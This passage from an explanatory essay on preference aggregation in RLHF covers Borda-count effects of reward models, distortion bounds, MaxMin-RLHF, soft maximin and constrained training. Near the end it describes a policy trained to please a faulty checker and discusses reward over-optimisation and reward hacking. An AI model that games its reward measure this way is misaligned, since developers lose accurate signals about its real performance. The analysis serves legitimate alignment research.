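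Critch and Russell work out what the robot should do instead. Before it observes anything, a Pareto-optimal policy does maximise a sum with fixed weights, as long as each person's expected utility comes from that person's own beliefs. But after the robot has made observations o, each person j counts in proportion to

$$w_j\,P_j(o)$$

where w_j is the initial weight and P_j(o) is the probability that person j's beliefs gave to those observations, taking the robot's own actions as given. Priority therefore shifts towards whoever predicted the observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, cutting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

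If each of them were only 60% sure, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice everything would score 18, less than splitting it would, so the robot would cut the cake whatever its colour. But small disagreements add up over repeated observations. If a shared robot makes ten independent observations, and Alice gave each a probability of 60% and Bob 40%, the ratio of their weights grows by half each time and reaches about 58 to 1. If two people have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

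### Is the shift fair?

The best argument for the bet is that both owners wanted it. Critch and Russell add that people are more likely to share a system if it offers each of them more, in this case 27 instead of 20. Families might share household robots, companies might share a security system, and two nations might build one powerful AI system together instead of racing to build their own. However, the loser has to keep to the agreement after the bet is settled, and a nation that has just lost most of its influence over a powerful system may not.

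The bet always gives a lower total than an even split. Whatever the cake's colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while the split gives them 20 each, for a total of 40. The bet also can't be better than the split for both of them on average. If the true chance of a red cake is p, Alice gets 30p on average and Bob gets 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, so they can't both be above 20. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of a red cake.

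Mongin (2016) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that a planner has no good reason to act on it, because people agree for incompatible reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose averaging people's beliefs as well as their utilities, and requiring the planner to follow a shared preference only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally gives a 50% chance of a red cake. The bet is then worth 15 to each of them, and the robot cuts the cake.

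Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, someone who learns that an equally well-informed person is 90% sure of the opposite has a reason to reconsider. If both moved to 50%, neither would want the bet. Critch and Russell acknowledge how much depends on this assumption and suggest that future work should help people share what they know first.

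Two adults who understand a bet about cake can reasonably make it, but the same rule is hard to defend for the dam. If the farmers predicted rainfall better than the residents did, the farmers' weight would rise and the residents would get less flood protection, even though a flood does just as much damage to people who were wrong about the rain. Chatbot users never agreed to such a bet. Developers should therefore shift weights this way only for owners who knowingly accept the risk.

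### How a reward model counts votes

The cake robot knew its owners' utilities. Chatbot developers usually have only comparisons, which they use for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r, and train the chatbot to earn a high reward. The usual reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula:

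$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This formula treats disagreement as random noise around a reward that everyone shares. If people want different things, fitting the formula amounts to holding a vote, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identifies the voting rule as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

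In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every answer, ranking answers by reward is the same as ranking them by Borda score, which is an answer's average win rate. They trace the proof's central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work. If the model predicted that an answer would win less often than it actually does, raising that answer's reward would improve the fit. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its Borda score. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the two rankings are the same.

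Suppose that 51% of people rank A over B over C, that the other 49% rank B over C over A, and that everyone always chooses accordingly. If each pair comes up equally often, the win rates are:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. The best-fitting rewards put B about 0.71 above A, which implies that 67% of people choose B over A, but only 49% do. The error arises because B's single reward must also fit the comparisons with C, in which people always choose B.

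Without C, A wins by 51% to 49%. But if the developers independently draw the answers for comparison, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the draws.

B may still be the better answer, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while 49% of people rank A last. If the majority only slightly prefers A, B is better on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and that its critics think this rewards blandness.

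The dependence on C is harder to defend. C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which would produce these rankings without adding any information about A and B. Language models often write many versions of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in the sample can determine which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers then have to decide how to measure similarity.

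*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand the rule can also manipulate it. In the example, the majority could pretend to prefer C to B. The scores would then be 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so the majority would get its favourite answer.

Even a routine step in preparing the data can change the winner. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A would win under this rule because it beats both other answers.

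Training can then magnify a small difference in reward. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a coefficient of 1, B's lead of 0.71 doubles its odds relative to A. If the coefficient is 0.1, the same lead multiplies those odds by more than a thousand.

Real reward models also score every answer with the same parameters, which can cause worse errors than the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about models that compute the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features. Of two answers, such a model can give the lower reward to the one everyone prefers, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may get this pair wrong.

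### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse off this can leave users. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). With a larger β, choices follow utilities more reliably. Someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and almost always if β is 10.

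A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy that the method learns, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison and there may be many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

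This factor is about 1.08 for β = 1, so the best possible guarantee is 92% of the achievable average utility. For β = 10, the factor is about 5.00 and the best possible guarantee is 20%.

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because noise in people's choices reveals how strongly they feel. If β is 1, people choose an answer they slightly prefer only a little more than half the time, and one they strongly prefer more often. If β is 10, they choose the better answer more than 99% of the time whether it is better by 0.5 or by 1.

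Gölz and colleagues prove the limit with a population of two groups whose votes cancel out. Suppose that β = 10 and that 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, while the majority rejects it only 52.5% of the time because it only slightly prefers the others. As a result, every pair of answers splits the votes 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of any other, but no number of these comparisons can reveal which answer it is.

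The best method by this measure is Nash learning from human feedback. Developers estimate how often people prefer each answer to each other answer, instead of giving each answer a reward. They then look for a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time on average. The rivals include the policy with the highest average utility, and at least tying with it limits how much lower the learned policy's average utility can be.

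| Method | No limit on drift from the original model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit that depends on β |
| Nash learning | Equals the optimal factor | Equals the optimal factor |

With β = 10 and no limit on drift, the proven upper bound is about 25 for standard RLHF and 5 for Nash learning. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also recommends the rule behind Nash learning, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. If one answer beats all the others, the policy always gives that answer. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy chooses among the three at random.

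Nash learning has a better worst case than the Borda count, but it does worse for some populations. Suppose that the 51% in the earlier example value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other 49% value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. If people always choose the answer they prefer, Nash learning picks A, with an average utility of 0.51, while the Borda count picks B, with 0.949. If β is 10, the majority chooses A over B only 73% of the time, so A wins 37% of comparisons between the two across the whole population, and both methods pick B.

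The exponential result for standard RLHF also requires unusual data. In the proof, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers that the chatbot has to choose between. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. If the comparisons use answers from the original model and the developers clip the rewards to limit extreme values, distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. Oko and colleagues conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have different preferences.

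Developers can also collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can tell them apart, and the time people take to choose may also show how much they care. But even perfect information about each person's preferences would not make utilities comparable between people. Distortion puts everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, which assumes an answer to the question Harsanyi's theorem left open.

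### Different answers for different users

All these methods give every user the same policy. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ask how much a chatbot could gain by using what it knows about each user, such as custom instructions or memories of past conversations. Their simplest example works like the question about the football season. Half of the users value the first of two answers at 1 and the second at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Any policy that responds to all users the same way has an average utility of 1/2, while one that knows each user's type can reach 1.

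The algorithm needs a list of groups in advance. Groups may overlap, since the same person can be young, an expert and a parent. Training separately for every combination of six groups could require 64 policies. The algorithm instead keeps one response rule per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the rules for their groups. Each comparison updates the rules for all of the user's groups.

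With enough data, every group gets at least the average utility of its own best fixed rule divided by the optimal factor. If β is 10, each group gets at least a fifth of that utility. Nash learning on the whole population guarantees this only for the overall average, which can stay high while a small group does badly. The per-group guarantee depends on how many users come from each group, so for a group with 1% of the users, developers need roughly 100 times as much data in total as they would to guarantee only the overall average.

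If people's groups are unrelated to their tastes, no method can improve on this guarantee. The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members nearly agree. Suppose β is 10, a group's best fixed rule gives its members an average of 0.90, and they would average 0.92 if each got their favourite answer. The general guarantee for this group is 0.18, but Brodkey and colleagues prove that the loss is at most about four times the 0.02 gap between those averages, which raises the guarantee to 0.82.

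They tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The groups were everyone together and five overlapping groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person in its training data, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well each policy served each group. On average, the distortion for the worst-served group was:

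| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |
| Choosing a coffee at random | 1.12 |

The two methods that learned one rule for everyone raised average utility but left several groups worse off than if their coffee had been chosen at random. Policy B shows the same pattern. Using information about the groups prevented most of this harm, but the advantage over random choice was small.

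In a second test, a language model played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with groups, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice. Random choice did so badly partly because two of the six explanations were factually wrong, so it gave a wrong answer a third of the time.

The theorem doesn't explain these results, because the main experiments assume that people always choose the option they rated higher, and the guaranteed share of utility falls to zero as choices become perfectly reliable. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data. So the study shows that group membership can help when it predicts taste, but it doesn't show how often it will help with the wide range of answers a chatbot can give.

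### Conflict or lost information?

A single policy can serve people badly for two reasons. First, their wants may conflict, so that no fixed rule suits everyone even if the developers know exactly what each person wants. This is true of the two types with opposite tastes, and more data won't raise their average above 1/2. Second, there may be a better fixed rule that the comparisons don't reveal, as with the special answer worth five times as much as the others.

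If the true objective is average utility, a Goodhart failure occurs only when information is lost. The learned reward is then a proxy that ranks the wrong policy highest, and training harder on it doesn't help. When people's preferences really do conflict, the policy may already have the highest average that any fixed rule can achieve. People it neglects can still object, but they are objecting to the choice of average utility as the objective.

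Developers with a sample of direct ratings could measure both problems. Suppose the learned policy has an average utility of 0.60, the best single rule for everyone would have 0.65, and using the best rule for each group would have 0.80. Better information about preferences could then raise average utility by up to 0.05, and treating the groups differently could raise it by another 0.15.

Personalisation removes a conflict if the system can tell users apart and each answer affects only the person who receives it. It doesn't reveal how strongly people feel, so comparisons from a group with mixed tastes are as uninformative as comparisons from the whole population. But if everyone in a group has the same favourite, the strength of their preferences doesn't matter. If the 4.8% in the earlier example were a known group, their comparisons would soon identify the special answer. Collecting several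 comparisons from each person can recover information that personalisation misses, though it can't reconcile opposite tastes.

### Choices that everyone shares

Personalisation doesn't help when one decision has to apply to everyone, as with the water level behind the dam. The shared systems that Critch and Russell describe often face the same constraint. For example, a security system that several nations own can respond to an attack in only one way.

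Many chatbot answers affect people other than the user. Someone who wants help harassing a neighbour would rate a chatbot highly for providing it. If the neighbour never uses the chatbot, no group in the comparison data represents the neighbour's interests.

Even when an answer affects only the user, giving people what they prefer can be a mistake. Halpern and colleagues report that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, which has led some researchers to call for limits on it. If half of a chatbot's users wrongly believe that a vaccine is dangerous, telling each half what it wants to hear would raise both halves' ratings but mislead one of them. Developers therefore need some standards, such as accuracy, that don't vary with the user's preferences.

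*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* treats conflict between people as a separate source of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and missing information. An AI system can perform well and be fully transparent while serving one group at another's expense. One example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the system have the least power to correct it. Residents of the same street can't each choose how often the police patrol it. The paper concludes that institutions have to settle such conflicts and give the people affected a way to challenge the outcome.

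That is a good reason not to leave the weights to engineers, but whoever sets the objective still needs a formula for combining people's interests. It doesn't have to be a weighted average. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, trains one policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

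## Rules that protect the worst-served objective

MaxMin-RLHF applies maximin, the best-worst-outcome rule that Rawls defended, to a policy's component rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{i}\ J_i(\pi)$$

Maximin picks policy A over policy B because A's lowest score is 0.6 and B's is 0.05. Other rules protect weak components less strictly, or protect a component that the developers chose in advance.

### Six rules and six choices

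Suppose the developers can choose among A, B and four other policies:

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Product | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.216 | Maximin |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.650 | 0.045 | Highest average |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.633 | 0.224 | Soft maximin, here the product |
| D | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.640 | 0.194 | At least 0.3 on every task, then highest average |
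| E | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.483 | 0.098 | Strict priority for task 3 |
| F | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.593 | 0.163 | Highest score on task 1, with at least 0.3 on the others |

Soft maximin gives low scores extra influence but still counts the rest. One family of such rules raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. At p = 1, this is the plain average and selects B. As p approaches 0, it ranks policies by the product of their scores and selects C. At p = −1, it already selects A. *Projection Optimization* (2025) studies rules with a similar parameter and connects p = −∞ with maximin training of language models.

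A minimum threshold requires developers to specify how much is enough. A small change in the threshold can change which option is selected. For example, raising it from 0.3 to 0.31 would rule out D and select C.

Strict priority selects E because E beats A by 0.05 on task 3, although A is better on both other tasks. A common compromise is to count the priority task only up to a threshold. If task 3 counted only up to 0.6, A and E would tie on it, and A would win on the other two. Gating, described earlier, applies a similar priority to each individual answer.

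All six rules here use average scores, so maximin would still rank the mine owner's coin toss, which averages (5, 5), above a guaranteed (4, 4).

### How training finds the weights

F comes from constrained optimisation, which maximises one reward while keeping others above set levels. The usual method gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier μ, a weight that changes during training:

$$L(\pi,\mu)=J_1(\pi)+\mu_2\,(J_2(\pi)-0.3)+\mu_3\,(J_3(\pi)-0.3),\qquad \mu_2,\mu_3\ge 0$$

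Training changes the policy to raise L. It also raises each task's multiplier while that task is below the floor and lowers it while the task is above the floor.

With both multipliers at zero, B is best because it scores 0.95 on task 1. But B is 0.25 below the floor on task 3, so μ₃ rises. Once μ₃ passes about 0.067, F has the higher L. F is 0.05 above the floor, so μ₃ then falls until B is best again. If training spends five sixths of its time at F and one sixth at B, the average score on task 3 is exactly the floor of 0.3, but a developer who stops training while it is at B still gets a policy below the floor.

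At μ₃ = 0.067, L is a weighted sum plus a constant. The constraint lets developers specify a level of performance and use training to find the weight that achieves it.

Maximin also amounts to choosing weights during training. The lowest component equals the lowest weighted average that any weights could produce, so maximin is like maximising a weighted sum while an opponent picks the weights. *MPO* (2025) uses this relationship to show that maximin training generalises weighted-sum training.

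Ramesh and colleagues limit the opponent that sets the task weights. They start by requiring that no two tasks' rewards differ by more than ε, but read literally, this rule could forbid an improvement to the strongest task. The version they optimise instead penalises the opponent by ε for each unit of weight it moves away from an equal split. The opponent then gains from moving weight from a better task to a worse one only if their rewards differ by more than ε. Setting ε to zero gives maximin, which in their experiments focused training on one task at a time. A large enough ε gives the plain average. *Chem-R* has a simpler control, a number that sets how strongly its sampling favours weaker tasks.

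### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. When developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, it averages the groups' choice probabilities in proportion to their share of the data. The theorem compares the resulting policy with one made for a single group u, judging both by that group's own reward minus the penalty for drifting from the original model. The loss to the group is at least

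$$\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

Here η_u is the group's share of the data, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Some other group's preferences are further from this group's than from anyone else's, and ε measures by how much. The remaining symbols are constants that depend on the reward model and the policy. For equally distinctive groups, 1 − η_u is 0.5 for a group with half the data and 0.9 for one with a tenth.

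The theorem requires ε to be positive and assumes that one reward model can reproduce the pooled preferences. Its exact form also looks doubtful, because the proof sketch squares the difference between the reward models, which should give the square of ε(1 − η_u), a smaller number. Two researchers also found a bug in an earlier proof of the lemma the theorem relies on, according to the paper's acknowledgments. The general point still holds, because averaging does pull the reward away from the preferences of a small, distinctive group.

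"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. When groups want opposite answers, any policy that treats them alike, including a maximin policy, falls short for at least one of them. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages some groups, but not that maximin avoids this problem.

The algorithm has two stages:

1. Sort people into groups. Starting with several reward models, assign each person to the model that best predicts their choices, refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle.
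2. Train the policy. At each step, estimate every group's average reward, find the group with the lowest, and update the policy to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. Simulated raters who wanted positive reviews supplied 80% of the comparisons, and those who wanted short ones supplied the other 20%. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

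The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When the two groups were the same size, reward models trained on pooled data predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. With equal-sized groups, the sorting stage assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

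GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The percentages of wins in three pairs of groups, with the minority second in each pair, were:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

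MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10-to-1 runs by 10 to 15 points for the minority. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting its reward models to equal-sized groups, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row. There the second group gains 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points, and with 50 prompts the smaller gains could easily be noise. A minority most needs the method when it supplies little of the data, but the experiment doesn't show whether the method works when that share is only a tenth.

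### When the worst-served group is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested that case and found a serious weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which learns each group's reward from that group's data alone. A small group therefore gets an unreliable reward model, and maximin then trains the policy on it. In a repeat of the film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

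Their remedy is to learn features of good answers from everyone's comparisons, and then learn only how much each group cares about each feature. They tested it on film reviews and on school maths problems, where the minority wanted long explanations in the form of guiding questions. The minority's average scores were:

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
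|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training reached 0.808 on reviews and about 0.41 on maths when it used the minority's true reward instead of a learned one. Most of the remaining loss on reviews therefore comes from estimating what the minority wants. Sharing features helps when data are scarce, but on maths the separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Mukherjee and colleagues designed both tests so that the groups had something in common, such as a liking for correct answers, and groups with little in common would have less to share.

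*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker support for separate reward models. The study simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Replacing one reward model with three raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. But the single model was less accurate than random guessing, which makes it a poor baseline. Although the paper discusses majorities and minorities, its raters were split evenly, with 20 in each group. The study also didn't train a policy.

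*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and its rivals make the aggregation rule more explicit, but does not treat them all as settled practice. The later work confirms that pooling can neglect minorities, but gives much less reason to think that strict maximin is the best response.

### Soft maximin in small worlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested gentler rules. Their most successful one transforms each reward x before adding them up:

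$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & x\le 0\end{cases}$$

A reward of 3 becomes about 1.4 and a reward of −3 becomes about −19, so a large gain on one objective rarely makes up for a large loss on another. The rule selects C from the six policies above.

The agents did jobs such as delivering bottles in four simple grid worlds. They earned one reward for doing the job and another for avoiding side effects, such as leaving dropped bottles behind. Smith and colleagues compared their rules with an older method that puts safety first up to a threshold. After 5,000 attempts, all the agents performed about equally well, but they made different numbers of mistakes while learning. With breakable bottles, the new rule averaged 5.57 on a combined score during training and the threshold method averaged 2.55. In a world with doors to close, the new rule averaged 4.31 and the threshold method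 4.51.

Soft maximin still performed well when the researchers multiplied the job reward by 100. When they multiplied the safety reward by 100 instead, its score with breakable bottles fell to −4.33, compared with −0.21 for the threshold method. Soft maximin does not need a threshold, but developers still have to choose the units of each reward.

Smith and colleagues also warn of decision paralysis. With dozens of objectives, nearly every action harms at least one, so a strict maximin agent may always prefer to do nothing. They suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when its cautious rule excludes the action with the highest plain sum across objectives and it has no other usable plan.

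### Keeping each reward in its useful range

Constraints can also stop training from over-optimizing a reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other text measures as a proxy for human judgement.

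Training on either reward alone made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The reward's value at that peak is called its proxy point. To find the best combination of the two rewards, a surface was fitted to the evaluation scores from all the runs. It peaked at different values from the two separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated. For example, if two rewards both favour longer replies, raising each to the level that was best on its own could make the replies too long.

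Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Because the constraint is an equality, a reward's multiplier can become negative, and training then lowers a reward that has overshot its proxy point. Both this method and one that treated the proxy points as minimums beat ordinary training on a weighted sum, even though the researchers gave each approach ten preliminary tuning runs. The equality version was also more stable than the weighted sum when they trained three times as long.

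Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse, as did using the separate proxy points instead of the joint ones. The method therefore depends on measuring the true objective, or something close to it, at least occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the usual convergence guarantee covers the average policy over training, not the final one. They found a way to search for the targets within a single run, but tested it with only two rewards.

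*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied constrained training to a learned reward model, using the most cautious of several estimated proxy points. It had only one reward, so it didn't test the effect of correlation between rewards. Constraints also don't reliably prevent shortcuts. In the maths experiments by Li and colleagues, both a minimum rule and a constrained rule led to short, mostly wrong answers.

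### Can a weighted mixture do the same job?

Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that taking a minimum is usually a mistake. If people know why caution is needed, they can put that knowledge into the candidate reward functions and then average them, weighted by probability.

The essay distinguishes three kinds of variables: those that are simply good to have more of, essential ones without which nothing else has value (such as conscious minds), and those that become disastrous past some point (such as suffering). An AI may not know which variables are of which kind. Suppose exactly one of 100 variables is essential, and the AI has no idea which. A plan that sacrifices one of them has a 1% chance of destroying all value. If the plan also doubles everything else, its value is 1.98 times the status quo under the weighted mixture but zero under the minimum, which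 treats every variable as if it were certain to be essential.

The problem is worse if one variable has already failed. The minimum is then stuck at a low value, and an agent that maximises it would sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of repairing that variable, even though the variable probably doesn't matter. An agent that maximises the weighted mixture would weigh the chance of success against the value it would give up.

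Armstrong concedes that a minimum may be safer in practice if people make mistakes when writing down all their trade-offs, and says the general argument is not fully proven. The mixture also works only if each variable is in the right category. If people classify something essential as merely good to have, the AI may trade all of it away.

A commenter replies that an adversary might choose the bad case. For example, a driver must take one of two roads, and an opponent has placed a single landmine where it will do the most damage. A driver who thinks each road is equally likely to be mined has no reason to prefer either, and may always take the left one. An opponent who expects this will mine the left road. Tossing a coin guarantees an even chance of avoiding the mine, and the driver can find this strategy by considering the worst case.

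The reply is right about opponents, because their choices depend on the driver's, but it doesn't justify maximin in most training. A logic puzzle doesn't get harder because developers have neglected it, so they can estimate its difficulty and importance and weigh them as usual. The worst case deserves more attention when people are trying to exploit the system, for instance by looking for requests that get past a chatbot's safety training.

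### One nearly hopeless task

Maximin ranks scores of (0.11, 0.12, 0.12) above scores of (0.10, 0.95, 0.95), even though this gains only 0.01 on the first task and loses 0.83 on each of the other two. If no policy can score much above 0.11 on the first task, that task determines the whole policy for almost no benefit.

Soft maximin handles this case better than maximin because the product is about 0.002 for the first policy and 0.090 for the second. A minimum threshold works no better than maximin if no policy can meet it. With a threshold of 0.3, neither policy qualifies, and the first task's multiplier keeps rising until the other rewards have almost no effect. Moskovitz and colleagues cap their multipliers, which limits the damage, but developers would still need to notice the problem and lower the threshold.

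A more principled repair is to measure each component against the best that any available policy achieves on it, and make the largest shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ \big(J_i^{\max}-J_i(\pi)\big)$$

If the best achievable scores are 0.12, 0.96 and 0.96, the largest shortfall is 0.84 for the first policy and 0.02 for the second, so the rule selects the second.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) developed this idea for prediction. In one example, a single estimate has to serve two quantities. One is always 0.1, and the other is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An estimate of 0.3 has average squared errors of 0.04 and 0.29, and an estimate of 0.6 has errors of 0.25 and 0.26. Between these two, minimising the worst error selects 0.6, although most of the second error is randomness that no estimate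 could remove. Minimising the largest shortfall selects 0.3, which is much better for the first quantity and almost as good for the second.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where the repair arguably chooses worse. Converted from errors to scores, with a small gap set at 0.01, it looks like this:

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Shortfalls | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
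| Y | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.51 and 0 | 0.51 |

The rule selects Y, although Z is almost as good on task 1 and far better on task 2. Maximin would select Z. The rule prefers Y because it judges task 1 against X, which does far better there than Y or Z. Without X, the rule would also select Z, so its choice between Y and Z depends on a policy that nobody should choose.

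Finding the best scores also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) notes that they are usually unknown, and runs a separate optimisation to estimate each one. With nine tasks, that could mean training nine specialist models. If the specialist for the third task got no learning signal and, like policy B, reached only 0.05, B would appear to have no shortfall on that task, and the rule would treat a neglected task as fully served.

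Even an accurately measured shortfall can hide a disadvantage. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups of people whose records contain different tests. A group with fewer tests on record may have a higher minimum error, so comparing raw errors between groups is misleading. If a group's excess error is zero, the model can't do better with the information it has. People in that group may still get worse predictions than others, and they would need more tests to get better ones.

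### When the weakest score comes from a faulty measure

So far, a low score has meant poor performance or a difficult task. It can also mean that the measure is wrong. Suppose an automatic checker rejects most correct answers to the third task:

| Policy | Measured scores | True success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Trained to please the checker | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 |

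Maximin, the product, a floor of 0.3 and strict priority for the third task all select the second policy, which is worse at everything. The plain average selects the honest policy, at 0.67 to 0.60, but only by luck, since it would have made the same choice if that policy's lowest score had reflected a genuine failure.

Measuring shortfalls doesn't help either, because a specialist trained on the third task might learn to satisfy the checker 95% of the time, which would make the honest policy's shortfall look even larger.

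Smith and colleagues again expect fewer Goodhart failures when no single objective can dominate, which may hold when all the scores are similar. But when one score is far below the others, maximin puts all the pressure on the measure behind that score, and their own rule puts most of it there. Under their rule, a small improvement counts about 80 times as much at a reward of −3 as at +3. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that strong optimisation can turn small imperfections in a proxy into systematic exploitation, so giving a faulty measure extra weight is likely to make its faults matter more.

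Upper limits on a reward, like those Moskovitz and colleagues enforce, can reduce this pressure, but finding the right limit also requires some measurement of the true objective. Before giving a lagging component more weight, developers should have people read a sample of the answers it scored poorly. If many of those answers are good, developers should fix the measure before they adjust the policy.
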